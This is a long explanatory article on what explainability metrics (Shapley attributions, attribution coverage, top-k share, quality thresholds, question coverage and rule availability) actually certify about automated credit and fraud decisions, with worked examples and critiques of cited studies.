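# What Explainability Metrics Establish About Automated Decision Systems

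## Automated decisions, explanations and what a metric can certify

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, a decision about a person, such as whether to grant a loan, block a card payment, stop a benefit or take down a post. Most such systems rely on a statistical model that turns facts about the person into a number. Many of these models are too complicated for anyone to follow by reading them, so researchers in explainable AI (XAI) develop methods for explaining their outputs. Researchers also try to measure how good those explanations are. Organisations that run the systems increasingly report such measurements themselves, for instance the share of decisions for which an explanation exists, or the share for which they can point to a written rule. What a high figure establishes depends first on what the explanations explain, and then on how the organisation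 computed the figure.

### From score to decision

In consumer credit, the model usually estimates the probability that an applicant will default. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, by Nair, Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo (2022), describes the basic arrangement, in which the lender chooses a threshold, accepts applicants whose estimated probability is at or below it, and declines the others. The threshold is lending policy and is not part of the model. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, by Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), points out that a lender may accept a fairly risky applicant if the interest rate is high enough, so refusing credit is different from predicting default.

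Some systems have more than one threshold. A design for payment decisions in *Trusted financial data for agentic commerce* (2026) approves transactions below one risk score, declines those above a higher one, and sends the rest to review. Each institution sets both thresholds. In fraud work, the size of that middle region can depend on staffing. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) describes a procedure for a manager to decide which score bands the software may handle alone, based on the available audit evidence and how many cases reviewers can take on.

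In the rule engine described in *AI Assisted Workflow Optimization and Automation* (2026), a hard regulatory match overrides the model whatever its output. The engine ranks a regulatory rejection above a risk block, and a risk block above a business approval. When false alarms increase, staff change the score threshold but not the legal rules. A payment blocked on Monday could therefore go through on Tuesday with the same score, and an explanation of the score would be identical on both days.

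People are often part of the system too. The student lender Earnest Operations ran applications through three stages of models, with "knockout rules" that triggered automatic declines in the first two, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which settled the state's investigation. Until 2018, underwriters could override the model's recommendation, and one manual adjustment could move an application across the approval threshold. Staff who declined an applicant by hand picked the stated reasons from a drop-down menu, and if the real reason was missing, they picked another. Some versions of the menu left out educational variables that the models used, such as the loan default rate at the applicant's college. Earnest denied the allegations and agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement that the ABA Banking Journal (2025) dates to 10 July 2025. If the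 allegations are right, even a flawless explanation of Earnest's risk score would have misdescribed any refusal that came from an underwriter or a knockout rule.

*Comment for 1002.9*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rules on credit refusal notices, covers lenders that combine a scoring model with human assessment. The lender must take its stated reasons from the component the applicant failed. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but fails the human assessment, the lender must give the human assessor's reasons, even if the model considered the same factors.

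### A refusal in numbers

A very small credit model is enough to show how far the score and the decision can come apart. It adapts an example from Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Four defects are either present or absent in an applicant's record:

- H, a short credit history
- U, high utilisation, meaning that the person has drawn most of the credit available to them
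- D, a delinquency, meaning a missed payment
- I, many recent inquiries from other lenders

A higher score is worse. The model adds 4 points if H and U occur together and nothing if only one does. It adds 3 for D and 2.5 for I. Shanklin and colleagues give no cut-off, so suppose the lender refuses credit above 6. An applicant with all four defects scores 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 9.5, and the lender turns her down.

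One way to explain the 9.5 is a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. The contributions of D and I are easy to assign, but the 4 points that H and U produce only together are harder to divide. The usual method is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share out the gains of a cooperative game. It adds the inputs one at a time, measures how much each changes the total, and averages those changes over every possible order. In *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, a talk for US insurance regulators, Sheh (2026) illustrates this with three people in a kayak who cover 9 km in an hour. Alice would cover 5 km alone but adds only 2 km when Bob and Carol are already aboard. Her average contribution over all boarding orders is 3⅙ km.

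In symbols, as Nair and colleagues give it, the value of input k is

$$\phi_k = \sum_{S \subseteq K \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|K|-|S|-1)!}{|K|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{k\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here K is the set of all inputs, S is any group of inputs that leaves out k, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before k. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have those of a reference profile to which she is compared. The reference here is a person with none of the four defects, who scores 0 and gets the loan.

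H changes the score only if U has already been added. The groups that contain U but not H are {U}, {U, D}, {U, I} and {U, D, I}. With four inputs in all, their weights are 1/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4, which add up to 1/2. H adds 4 to the score of each group, so its value is 4 × 1/2 = 2. Swapping H and U in this calculation gives U a value of 2 as well. D adds 3 in every order and I adds 2.5, so those are their values. The four values add up to 2 + 2 + 3 + 2.5 = 9.5.

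That agreement holds in every case, because Shapley values always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) observes that exact addition shows that such attributions account for the chosen comparison, but not whether the comparison was suitable. The number of combinations to evaluate also grows quickly, from 16 for four inputs to more than a trillion for forty, so SHAP, the family of software commonly used to calculate Shapley values, generally relies on shortcuts and approximations for real models.

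The values so far divide the score, but the applicant received a refusal. The same formula can divide the refusal if v(S) equals 1 when the lender refuses and 0 when it approves. Under this model, a refusal requires both H and U, plus at least one of D and I, because H and U alone score 4, and D and I alone score 5.5.

| Defect | Part of the score | Part of the refusal | Score without this one defect | Outcome without it |
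|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, short history | 2 | 5/12 | 5.5 | approval |
| U, high utilisation | 2 | 5/12 | 5.5 | approval |
| D, delinquency | 3 | 1/12 | 6.5 | refusal |
| I, many inquiries | 2.5 | 1/12 | 7 | refusal |
| All four | 9.5 | 1 | | |

The order is reversed. Delinquency contributes most to the score, yet the lender would still have refused without it. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the input with the largest Shapley value has no effect on the decision. It has three inputs, a score of 22 and a cut-off of 1. Dividing the decision among the inputs, instead of the score, does not fully solve the problem. They give two scoring functions for which the decision is divided equally between the same two inputs, even though reversing the outcome requires changing both inputs under one function and just one of them, whichever it is, under the other.

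### Rules and counterfactuals

Attributions and rules are both kinds of explanation artefact, the general term for any output an organisation stores or displays as its explanation. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of expert views on explanations under European data protection law, used a credit example in which five conditions, including "checking_account <= 0.16" and "savings_account <= 0.33", together lead to the verdict "bad credit class". For the small lender, a rule might be "if the history is short, utilisation is high and there is a delinquency, refuse". This rule has no exceptions, because those three defects alone score 7, which is enough for refusal. A rule with inquiries in place of the delinquency scores 6.5 and also has no exceptions. Both rules fit the same applicant, and the lender chooses which one she hears about.

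A counterfactual explanation identifies input changes that would have changed the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues also require the set of changed inputs to be minimal, meaning that changing only some of them would not reverse the decision. With the defect-free reference as the baseline, the refusal has three such explanations. Lower utilisation alone would have reversed it, as would a longer history alone. Clearing both the delinquency and the inquiries would also have reversed it, by leaving a score of 4, but clearing only one would not.

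All of these artefacts describe the model correctly, but they could give readers quite different ideas of what went wrong. A reader who sees the score's attribution will look first at the missed payment, while one who sees the counterfactual about utilisation will think of paying down a card.

### Who the explanation is for

Which artefact is better depends on who has to use it. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists three audiences: staff who work with the system's output and must pass on its meaning, people whom the decision affects, and auditors or other outside reviewers. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) makes similar distinctions and adds the developers who debug the model. Developers and front-line staff can both count as the operator's side.

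The operator needs to understand the system's behaviour well enough to run and repair it. The small lender, for example, needs to know that history and utilisation have an effect only in combination, which the four numbers 2, 2, 3 and 2.5 do not show. A developer would want the model's outputs for several combinations of defects, in technical terms that would be of little use to an applicant.

According to the ICO guidance, a person affected by a single decision can use the reasons behind it to challenge the decision if the reasoning looks flawed, or otherwise to work out what to change to do better next time. Knowing which data was used also lets people object that an entry was wrong. If a card company had misreported the applicant's utilisation, a useful explanation would lead her to check that entry, but the attribution of her score ranks it joint last.

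An auditor examines many decisions and the organisation behind them. Gilpin and colleagues say that auditors and regulators need comparisons, an aggregate review of performance, and the trail of both algorithmic and human decisions. The ICO guidance separates outcome-based explanations, which concern a particular result, from process-based ones, which concern how the organisation designed and governs the system. An auditor will want plenty of process-based explanations. The rule engine in *AI Assisted Workflow Optimization and Automation* gives a rule number, a fragment of evidence and a version number as its explanation. This is close to ideal for someone reconstructing what the system did in the past, but it tells the customer almost nothing.

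Readers can interpret a single figure for "explainability" only if they know which audience it applies to, because an explanation that helps people in one role may not help people in another. Gilpin and colleagues go further and call an explanation made for one role useless to people in another. This seems too strong, since an applicant and a developer could both use the counterfactual about utilisation.

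### When a metric certifies something

Accuracy, stability and intelligibility cannot be measured directly. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) use two terms from the social sciences to describe this problem. A construct is the thing one cares about, such as socioeconomic status or the risk that someone will reoffend. Its operationalisation is the quantity one computes in its place. Substituting one for the other requires assumptions, and they argue that many of the harms attributed to computational systems come from a mismatch between the construct and its operationalisation.

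Explanation metrics also rely on proxies. In *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, Stefanowski (2026) lists common ones, such as whether identical cases get identical explanations and whether the explanation is compact, and warns that an explanation can meet them without being useful or correct. Even proxies for a single property can give conflicting results, as Shanklin and colleagues show for faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour on the case.

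We can test whether a metric certifies a property by imagining a system whose explanations lack that property and asking whether it would still score well. The metric certifies the property if such a system could not easily do so. "Easily" requires judgement, because a determined cheat can defeat most measurements. The most important systems to consider are the ones that are easy to build, which an organisation might produce through haste or indifference without meaning to deceive.

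Checking that attributions add up to the score verifies their sum but not the individual values. A program could pass this check for every applicant by dividing the total equally, for example by reporting 2.375 for each of four defects when the total is 9.5. These attributions would contain no information about how the model treats any input.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stability index equal to 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance an explanation moves under a small disturbance, such as noise in the input, a retrained model or a slight shift in the population. Suppose a program draws one list of random numbers and attaches it to every decision as the explanation. The list never changes, so Δ is zero and the index reaches its maximum of 1 for all three disturbances, although the list explains nothing about the decisions.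 A high score therefore certifies little. The paper offers the index as a complement to tests of faithfulness, and it is useful in that role because a low score would still expose explanations that change without good reason.

User ratings are open to the same objection. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had people solve chess puzzles with a program's recommended moves. One group got no explanation, a second got an empty one, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got one with content, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Shymanski and colleagues conclude that most explanations raise satisfaction regardless of their quality, which makes "better than no explanation" a weak standard. Gilpin and colleagues cite a similar finding from a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, in which people were content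 with empty information as long as it had the grammatical form of a reason.

Inspecting the explanations more closely will not always help. Sheh distinguishes explanations meant to reflect the process by which a system reached its output from those meant only to be consistent with what it did, and he places SHAP among the latter. He notes that it is usually impossible to tell from the outside which kind one has. A test therefore has to intervene somewhere, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes one that does. The tester trains a second model on data with randomised outcomes, so that it learns only noise, and compares its explanations with those of the properly trained model. If explanations depend on what a model has learned, the two sets should differ. The fixed random list would fail because it would be the same for both models. An accurate attribution of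 the risk score should pass, even for an applicant whom a knockout rule had rejected before the score was used.

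## Attribution coverage: counting the decisions that have an explanation

The easiest explainability figure for an organisation to produce is a count of the decisions that come with an explanation. When the explanations are feature attributions, the obvious name for this count is attribution coverage, but researchers have no agreed definition of that term, and the three papers below use it or similar terms for measures that don't count decisions. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), it means the proportion of important sentences in a prompt that receive between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the attribution. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) uses "coverage" for the proportion of a text's attributable parts that have a valid attribution. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the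 Image Domain* (2022) describes "Impact Coverage", the overlap between the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and a patch that testers added to the image to fool the model.

An online catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, comes closer. It defines coverage as the fraction of inputs for which a method gives a valid result, and it leaves the meaning of "valid" "intentionally broad". For automated decision systems, at least four different quantities could be called coverage.

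| Measure | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution coverage | Decisions with any attribution | Decisions in the period |
| Top-k share | Attribution carried by the k largest inputs | Attribution carried by all inputs |
| Quality-threshold coverage | Decisions whose explanation reaches a set quality score | Decisions in the period, or a sample of them |
| Question coverage | Questions that the explanatory material answers | Questions on a chosen list |

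Only attribution coverage and quality-threshold coverage count decisions. A top-k share describes a single attribution, and question coverage describes a body of text, so an organisation has to average the scores or set a pass mark before reporting either measure for a whole system.

### Any attribution at all

Cavallo, in *AI Governance Metrics Playbook*, a free guide by a developer of credit risk models, recommends an "Explanation Coverage Rate". Restricted to attributions, it is

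$$\text{attribution coverage} = \frac{\text{decisions with an attribution}}{\text{all decisions in the period}}$$

The target is 100% for systems that make consequential decisions about individuals, such as credit or employment decisions. A decision counts as covered if the organisation could generate a list of its main factors on demand, even if it never does. SHAP software returns numbers for almost any input the model accepts, so installing it is usually enough to reach the target. Cavallo separately tracks whether recipients understand their explanations, with a target of 85%.

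Shapley values can be defined for almost any model. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) defines them for any function that assigns a number to every group of inputs. Suppose the small lender replaces its credit model with a table of random scores for the 16 combinations of defects, keeping only the 0 for a clean record. For the applicant with all four defects, the table might give 7 for H alone, 2 for H and U, 8 for H, U and D, and 9.5 for all four. When the defects are added in that order, H contributes +7, U contributes −5, D contributes +6 and I contributes +1.5. These contributions add up to 9.5 because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once. The same cancellation happens in all 24 orders, so the averages also add up to 9.5. The applicant receives a complete and exact attribution, but she would have to compare her case with others to find out that the lender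 had drawn the scores at random.

The lender could go further and ignore the applicant's record, drawing her score from a random number generator seeded with her application number. Adding or removing a defect then does not change her score, so every Shapley value is zero. These values correctly add up to the difference between her scores with and without the defects, which is also zero, and attribution coverage is still 100%.

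All-zero explanations occur in practice too. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019), SHAP returned all zeros for an Android app that a malware detector had correctly classified as harmless. SHAP estimated the attributions by flipping features at random and checking whether the verdict changed. Harmless features far outnumbered malicious ones, so the flips could leave the verdict unchanged. The paper proposes a completeness criterion, which a method meets if it can produce a non-degenerate explanation for every possible input. A lender that excluded all-zero lists from its count would expose the random number generator, but the random table would still pass.

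Defenders of Shapley values often point out that no other attribution satisfies the same four conditions. *The Explanation Game* (2019) lists them: an input that never changes the total gets zero, inputs that always contribute equally get equal values, the values sum to the total, and the attribution of a weighted sum of two functions is the same weighted sum of their attributions. The attribution of the random table meets all four. Meeting them offers little assurance because, as *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) explains, they govern how the method combines the values of different groups of inputs, not the choice of function that supplies those values. Problems also arise with models that are not absurd. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that for some classifiers, Shapley values give more importance to inputs that are irrelevant to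 a prediction than to relevant ones.

An attribution is also only one kind of explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that most attribution methods do not show what would happen if someone changed an input in the real world. An organisation may therefore have 100% attribution coverage without having told any customer what to do about a refusal.

To calculate an attribution, the program needs the applicant's input values, a working copy of the model and a reference. If the organisation stores an attribution at the moment of each decision, coverage near 100% therefore shows that the pipeline ran and logged the inputs for nearly every decision. A sudden fall is a useful warning for the operator, because a data feed may have failed or a new product may be bypassing the logging.

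A coverage figure is reliable only if the organisation counts decisions from an independent record, such as the letters it sent or the accounts it opened. If it counts them from the explanation pipeline's own log, a decision that never reached the pipeline is missing from both the numerator and the denominator. Attributions that an organisation generates only on request establish even less, because they show that the model runs today but not that it is the version that made the decision.

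### Which decisions to count

Suppose the small lender handles 1,000 applications in a month and refuses 200 of them. A knockout rule rejects 40 of those 200 before the model scores them, so they have no score to attribute. Later, 20 of the refused applicants contest the decision, including 12 whom the knockout rule rejected. The lender works out counterfactual explanations only for the 20 contested cases.

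| Decisions in the denominator | Number | With an attribution | With a counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications the model scored | 960 | 960 (100%) | 8 (0.8%) |
| All applications | 1,000 | 960 (96%) | 20 (2%) |
| Refusals | 200 | 160 (80%) | 20 (10%) |
| Contested refusals | 20 | 8 (40%) | 20 (100%) |

The lender could truthfully report attribution coverage anywhere from 40% to 100%. Cavallo's formula divides by "total model decisions", which gives 100% if taken literally. Approvals raise the figure in the second row, although few people who get a loan ask why. The share of refusals that have an explanation is much more informative for the people the system turns down, provided it includes refusals that never reached the model.

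Covering only some decisions can be reasonable. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) proposes a payment system with SHAP as the lightweight general layer and counterfactuals for blocked payments that enter a dispute. Generating counterfactuals for every blocked payment would add delay and could push the system past its 200-millisecond limit at busy times. Coverage of 2% could result from a sensible design like this one, but a reader needs the denominator to tell whether it does.

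Coverage also depends on the unit being counted. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) tests a gate that lets software enforce rules automatically only in communities whose past decisions meet certain thresholds, and sends decisions from the rest to human review. Across 270 communities and 109,186 decisions, the gate covers 78.6% of the decisions but a smaller share of the communities, which implies that passing communities are larger than average. Someone in a small community who relied on the 78.6% could easily misjudge their own chance of being covered.

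### How much of the score the reasons carry

Explanations for customers usually list a few reasons and leave out the rest. The top-k share measures how much of the attribution the listed reasons account for. With the inputs ranked by the size of their attributions, and d inputs in all, it is

$$\text{top-}k\text{ share} = \frac{|\phi_{(1)}| + \dots + |\phi_{(k)}|}{|\phi_{(1)}| + \dots + |\phi_{(d)}|}$$

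The applicant's score of 9.5 divides into 3 points for the delinquency, 2.5 for the inquiries, and 2 each for the short history and the high utilisation. The two largest reasons account for 5.5 points, or 58% of the score, and the three largest account for 7.5 points, or 79%. If the lender requires the listed reasons to cover 80% of the score, it has to list all four, which is everything the model considers.

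The result changes if the lender attributes the refusal instead of the score. The short history and the high utilisation then receive 5/12 each, for a total of 83%. Two reasons are now enough to meet the threshold, but they are not the two with the largest attributions for the score.

The vertical bars in the formula, which remove minus signs, also affect the top-2 share. Suppose an applicant has every defect except the delinquency, and the reference person has only the delinquency. The applicant scores 6.5 and the reference person scores 3. The difference of 3.5 is the sum of 2, 2 and 2.5 for the applicant's defects and −3 for his lack of a delinquency. Without the bars, the two largest positive reasons would account for 4.5 of 3.5 points, or 129%. With them, the top-2 share is 58% again, but the largest "reason" is now his lack of a delinquency, which counts in his favour and would make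 no sense in a refusal letter.

A high top-k share shows that a short list leaves out little of the attribution, but not that the attribution is correct. A program that assigned all 9.5 points to one input for every applicant would have a top-1 share of 100%, and its numbers would still add up. Any model with eight inputs or fewer automatically has a top-8 share of 100%. A low share may accurately reflect a model that relies a little on each of fifty inputs.

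### Explanations above a quality bar

A stricter count includes a decision only if its explanation is good enough. If Q is a quality score and τ is the lowest acceptable value,

$$\text{quality-threshold coverage} = \frac{\text{decisions with } Q \ge \tau}{\text{decisions examined}}$$

Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, build such a bar into the decision process. Their system withholds a prediction and passes the case to a person when a program called REX predicts that the explanation will be poor. REX is trained on attributions, with measurements of their faithfulness and stability and labels for their overall quality. On five datasets, with simulated human judgements, REX ranked a good explanation above a bad one between 67% and 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking cases by the model's own confidence worked much less well. On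 a dataset about sleep the figure was only 24%, which means that the model's more confident predictions tended to have worse explanations, so an organisation cannot assume that a confident prediction has a sound explanation.

The choice of τ largely determines the coverage. In these experiments, Stradiotti and colleagues labelled the 10% least faithful explanations and the 10% least stable as low quality. A relative cutoff like this is reasonable for comparing ways of spotting bad explanations, but it would be close to meaningless as a reported metric, because between 10% and 20% of explanations would fail these two criteria however good or bad they all were. Stradiotti and colleagues also suggest setting τ so that the number of withheld cases matches what human reviewers can handle, so coverage would then vary with staffing.

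Withholding decisions creates a second way to inflate coverage. If the software hands every poorly explained case to a person, every decision it still makes meets the explanation threshold, so coverage among automated decisions is always 100%. The informative figure is then the share of cases it hands over.

### TRACE and its arithmetic

Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, applies a quality bar to a fraud detection system that processes 50,000 transactions a day at an unnamed financial company. TRACE is a framework of seven measuring instruments, parts of which are the subject of a provisional US patent application. The quality score for one decision is

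$$Q = 0.5\,EC + 0.3\,CMC + 0.2\,TS$$

Explanation confidence (EC) is the share of the prediction's variance that the eight largest SHAP features cover, with 0.80 as the standard. Cross-method consistency (CMC) is the agreement between the rankings of SHAP and LIME, another attribution method. Temporal stability (TS) is the similarity of explanations for comparable transactions from one week to the next. The threshold, set through a four-week consultation with compliance staff, lawyers and others, is 0.75, or 0.90 for transactions above $10,000. When several explanation methods are available, only the best score for each decision counts, so adding a method can raise the result but not lower it.

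Pathak's Explainability Debt Score is the share of sampled decisions with Q below the threshold, or 1 minus the quality-threshold coverage. Each week the company sampled 500 decisions, 60% at random from all transactions and 40% from those above $10,000. Over twelve months the debt score rose from 0.11 to 0.23 while the model's accuracy stayed at 98.46%. Auditors then asked why the system had denied a particular transaction. SHAP was running and LIME was available, so the company could have reported full attribution coverage that day, but staff could not explain the denial to the required standard.

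The published numbers don't support either of Pathak's two main conclusions from the case. The first is that 78% of the debt, or 0.18 of the 0.23, came from transactions above $10,000, which made up 12% of the volume and had a debt score of 0.62. The second is that a straight line fitted to the weekly scores predicted the audit failure six months ahead.

A category with 12% of the volume and a failure share of 0.62 contributes 0.12 × 0.62, or about 0.07, to the overall score, which is roughly a third of 0.23. To contribute 0.18, it would need a failure share of 1.5, which is impossible because a share cannot exceed 1. The extra sampling of large transactions does not explain the 0.18 either. If the 300 random draws contained the usual 12%, large transactions made up about 236 of the 500, or 47%. Without reweighting, they would contribute 0.29, which is more than the overall score.

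The forecast has similar problems. Pathak gives the slope of the line as 0.008 a week, which would be a rise of 0.41 over the 51 weeks from first measurement to last. The scores rose by 0.12, or about 0.0024 a week. The system's limit was a debt score of 0.25. In week 26 the score was 0.17, and the forecast was that it would cross the limit in week 50. At the stated slope it would have crossed in week 36, and at the slope in the published scores around week 60. Pathak counts the forecast as a success because the "actual breach" came in week 52. Week 52 was the date of the audit, and the score that day was 0.23, below the limit, so no breach had occurred on the framework's own definition. A simple random sample of 500 also has a margin of error of nearly 0.04 at that score, too wide to tell 0.23 from 0.25.

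Smaller discrepancies make it hard to reconstruct what happened. The score for week 39 is 0.20 in the table of results and 0.23 in the text. The table lists EC at 0.14 and TS at 0.03 for the first week. If these are average quality values, the average Q cannot have been above 0.38 even with perfect agreement between SHAP and LIME, which is inconsistent with 89% of decisions clearing 0.75. They may be failure rates, but Pathak does not say so and gives no figures for CMC.

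TRACE includes a monthly check in which experts say whether they find the explanations acceptable. Pathak lists this check among the measurements made during the study, but the results do not include an acceptance rate. This is the most serious gap, because without that rate there is no evidence that an explanation with a Q of 0.80 is more useful to an auditor than one with a Q of 0.70.

Q also has no term for whether the explanation concerns the actual decision, so an attribution of the model's score could meet the threshold even when a fixed rule had blocked the payment.

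Still, an average can hide failures among the riskiest decisions. If the reported figures are right, large transactions made up 12% of the total and had a failure share of 0.62, compared with 0.23 overall. The other 88% of transactions therefore had a failure share of about 0.18, so large transactions were more than three times as likely to lack an adequate explanation. Some of that difference may come from the stricter standard applied to large transactions. But any organisation could fail to explain every decision in a category with 12% of its volume and still report 88% coverage. Pathak proposes a separate daily check of 100 decisions in each critical category, which fails if even one explanation is inadequate. Even if that rule is too strict, reporting critical categories separately is sensible and takes little extra work.

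### Questions the material answers

An applicant who receives an attribution may still have questions, such as what counts as an inquiry or how long a missed payment stays on her record. Question coverage starts from a list of such questions and measures how many of them the material answers:

$$\text{question coverage} = \frac{\text{questions answered}}{\text{questions on the list}}$$

Sovrano and Vitali (2023), in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, develop a graded version called the degree of explainability, or DoX. They take from the philosopher Peter Achinstein the idea that to explain something is to answer questions about it with the aim of producing understanding. Their software splits a text into short statements and sorts them by topic. A language model then rates, from 0 to 1, how pertinent each statement is to basic questions about its topic, such as why, how, what and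 when. The software discards near-duplicates and ratings below a threshold t, adds up the remaining ratings, and averages over all topics and question types:

$$\text{average DoX} = \frac{1}{|A|\,|Q|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{q \in Q} \;\sum_{\substack{d \in D_a \\ p(d,\,q_a) \ge t}} p(d, q_a)$$

Here A is the set of topics, Q is now the set of question types, D_a is the set of statements about topic a, and p is the rating of statement d as an answer to question q about that topic.

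Sovrano and Vitali illustrate this with a sentence saying that aspirin treats pain and inflammation because it blocks the production of prostaglandins. The topics are aspirin, pain, inflammation and prostaglandins, the questions are why and how, and t is 0.5. The two distinct statements about aspirin rate 0.8 and 0.6 for why, and 0.6 and 0.8 for how, which gives 1.4 for each question. The one statement about prostaglandins rates 0.6 and 0.8, an average of 0.7. The statements about pain and inflammation rate at most 0.4, which is below t, so they count as zero. The average over the four topics is (1.4 + 0 + 0 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.525.

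DoX has no upper limit because each further pertinent statement adds to the sum, so aspirin's score of 1.4 is not a percentage. DoX can rank two texts on the same topics, but a score of 0.525 means little by itself. Sovrano and Vitali do not specify what score would satisfy a law.

In tests of the metric, removing the explanation from a credit approval system's output cut its DoX from 0.83 to 0.22. For a heart disease predictor, the drop was from 0.79 to 0.34. These changes are large and in the expected direction, but distinguishing an explanation from none is an easy test. The results by question type are less reassuring. When a second language model did the rating, the credit system's explanation scored 0.41 on "why" questions, 0.51 on "where" and 0.67 on "when", even though its purpose was to say why an application had failed. The ratings may depend more on whether a statement is on the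 right topic than on whether it answers the question.

Two user studies provided a further test, with 103 people for the credit system and 89 students for the heart predictor. Some participants saw only the system's ordinary output and explanation. Others also had more than 50 web pages of background material, which raised the DoX from 0.50 to 7.45 for credit and from 0.17 to 8.65 for heart disease. Everyone then took a multiple-choice quiz. On questions whose answers were not in the ordinary output, people with the background material did significantly better in both studies. This is unsurprising, since only they had access to the answers. Sovrano and Vitali had also taken the topics for the DoX calculation from the quizzes.

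The direct comparison between DoX and quiz scores provides much weaker evidence. The correlation was 0.62 and not statistically significant (p = 0.38), which is consistent with a standard test on four data points. Although the studies had 192 participants, the sample size for this correlation is the number of explanatory systems compared, and a handful is too few to show that a higher DoX goes with better understanding.

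A false explanation can also score well. Sovrano and Vitali say that DoX assumes the material is true, and that users should combine it with a measure of correctness. Suppose the small lender wrongly tells the applicant in a letter that she would have got the loan without her missed payment, when she would still have scored 6.5. A letter that correctly said the same about her utilisation would not clearly score higher on DoX, because both letters address the same question in equally pertinent terms. A low score is more informative, since text that omits a topic scores zero for it. The metric is therefore useful for finding gaps in documentation before paying for a user study.

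The score then depends on who writes the list of questions. In *An Empirical Study on Compliance with Ranking Transparency in the Software Documentation*, Sovrano, Lognoul and Bacchelli (2023) took their questions from an EU regulation that requires online platforms to explain how they rank products and websites, and used them to assess six platforms, including Amazon and Google. One question was originally whether the documentation gave *all* the main ranking factors. No platform states that its list is exhaustive, which caused trouble for the automated scoring, so Sovrano and colleagues dropped the word "all". This made the scoring more precise, but it no longer covered whether a platform is holding a factor back, which a business would want to know.

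Credit has no standard list of this kind. The ICO guidance could supply a starting point of twelve headings, since it describes six types of explanation, each with a process side and an outcome side. For auditors, *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) scores types of system on six kinds of evidence and gives full marks only where the system's structure guarantees that the evidence will be available. One of the six is the decision boundary, the line between cases with different outcomes. A rule-based system gets full marks for it because its thresholds are written into the rules. Because attributions only approximate the boundary, a machine-learning model with SHAP gets partial marks, which do not count towards the total.

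## Rule availability: having a rule to point to

Rule availability is the share of decisions for which an organisation can produce or cite a rule. A rule seems a firmer explanation than a list of contributions because anyone with the file can check whether its conditions hold. The metric has the same denominator problems as attribution coverage, and its numerator is ambiguous because an organisation can "have a rule" for a decision in three different senses.

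### Deciding by a rule, imitating with one, citing one

Sometimes the software applies the rule directly, as with the knockout rules at the student lender Earnest. If such a rule is in the code and the log records that it fired, the organisation knows exactly what triggered the refusal.

Other rules are extracted afterwards, when an analyst fits simple rules to the outputs of the complicated model that made the decisions. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method for doing this with a small number of compact rule sets. An extracted rule establishes only that it agreed with the model, at some measured rate, on the cases where someone compared them.

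An organisation can also cite a rule as grounds for a decision, such as a section of a statute or a clause in its terms of use. The citation shows that the rule exists and that the organisation has invoked it. But the software may never have used the rule, and the case may not fall under it.

The small lender could offer all three to the applicant with a short history (H), high utilisation (U), a delinquency (D) and many inquiries (I). Its operative rule is "refuse if the score is above 6". An extracted rule is "refuse if H, U and D are all present". As a ground, it might cite a clause in its lending policy about unacceptable risk.

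Only the operative rule certainly took part in the decision, but she learns almost nothing from it because its condition is the model's own output. It would still be true if the lender had drawn the scores at random. One way to exclude such rules from the count is to ask whether someone could tell from her file, without running the model, that the rule applied. The extracted rule passes this test, but the policy clause fails unless the policy also defines unacceptable risk.

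### Coverage and precision

*Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) is the source of much of the vocabulary for measuring rules. A decision set is an unordered collection of if-then rules, each of which a reader can understand alone. A decision list joins its rules with "else", so the third applies only when the first two do not. In the paper's example of a list, one rule classifies patients with a BMI of at least 0.2 (on a rescaled measure) and an age of at least 60 as having diabetes. This rule applies only to patients who match neither of two earlier rules, on lung cancer and depression. An organisation that quotes one line of a decision list may therefore misstate its own rule.

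The cover of a rule r is the set of cases that meet its conditions. For a set of rules R and N cases,

$$\text{coverage}(R) = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{r \in R} \text{cover}(r)\right|}{N} \qquad \text{precision}(r) = \frac{\text{cases in cover}(r)\text{ decided as } r \text{ predicts}}{|\text{cover}(r)|}$$

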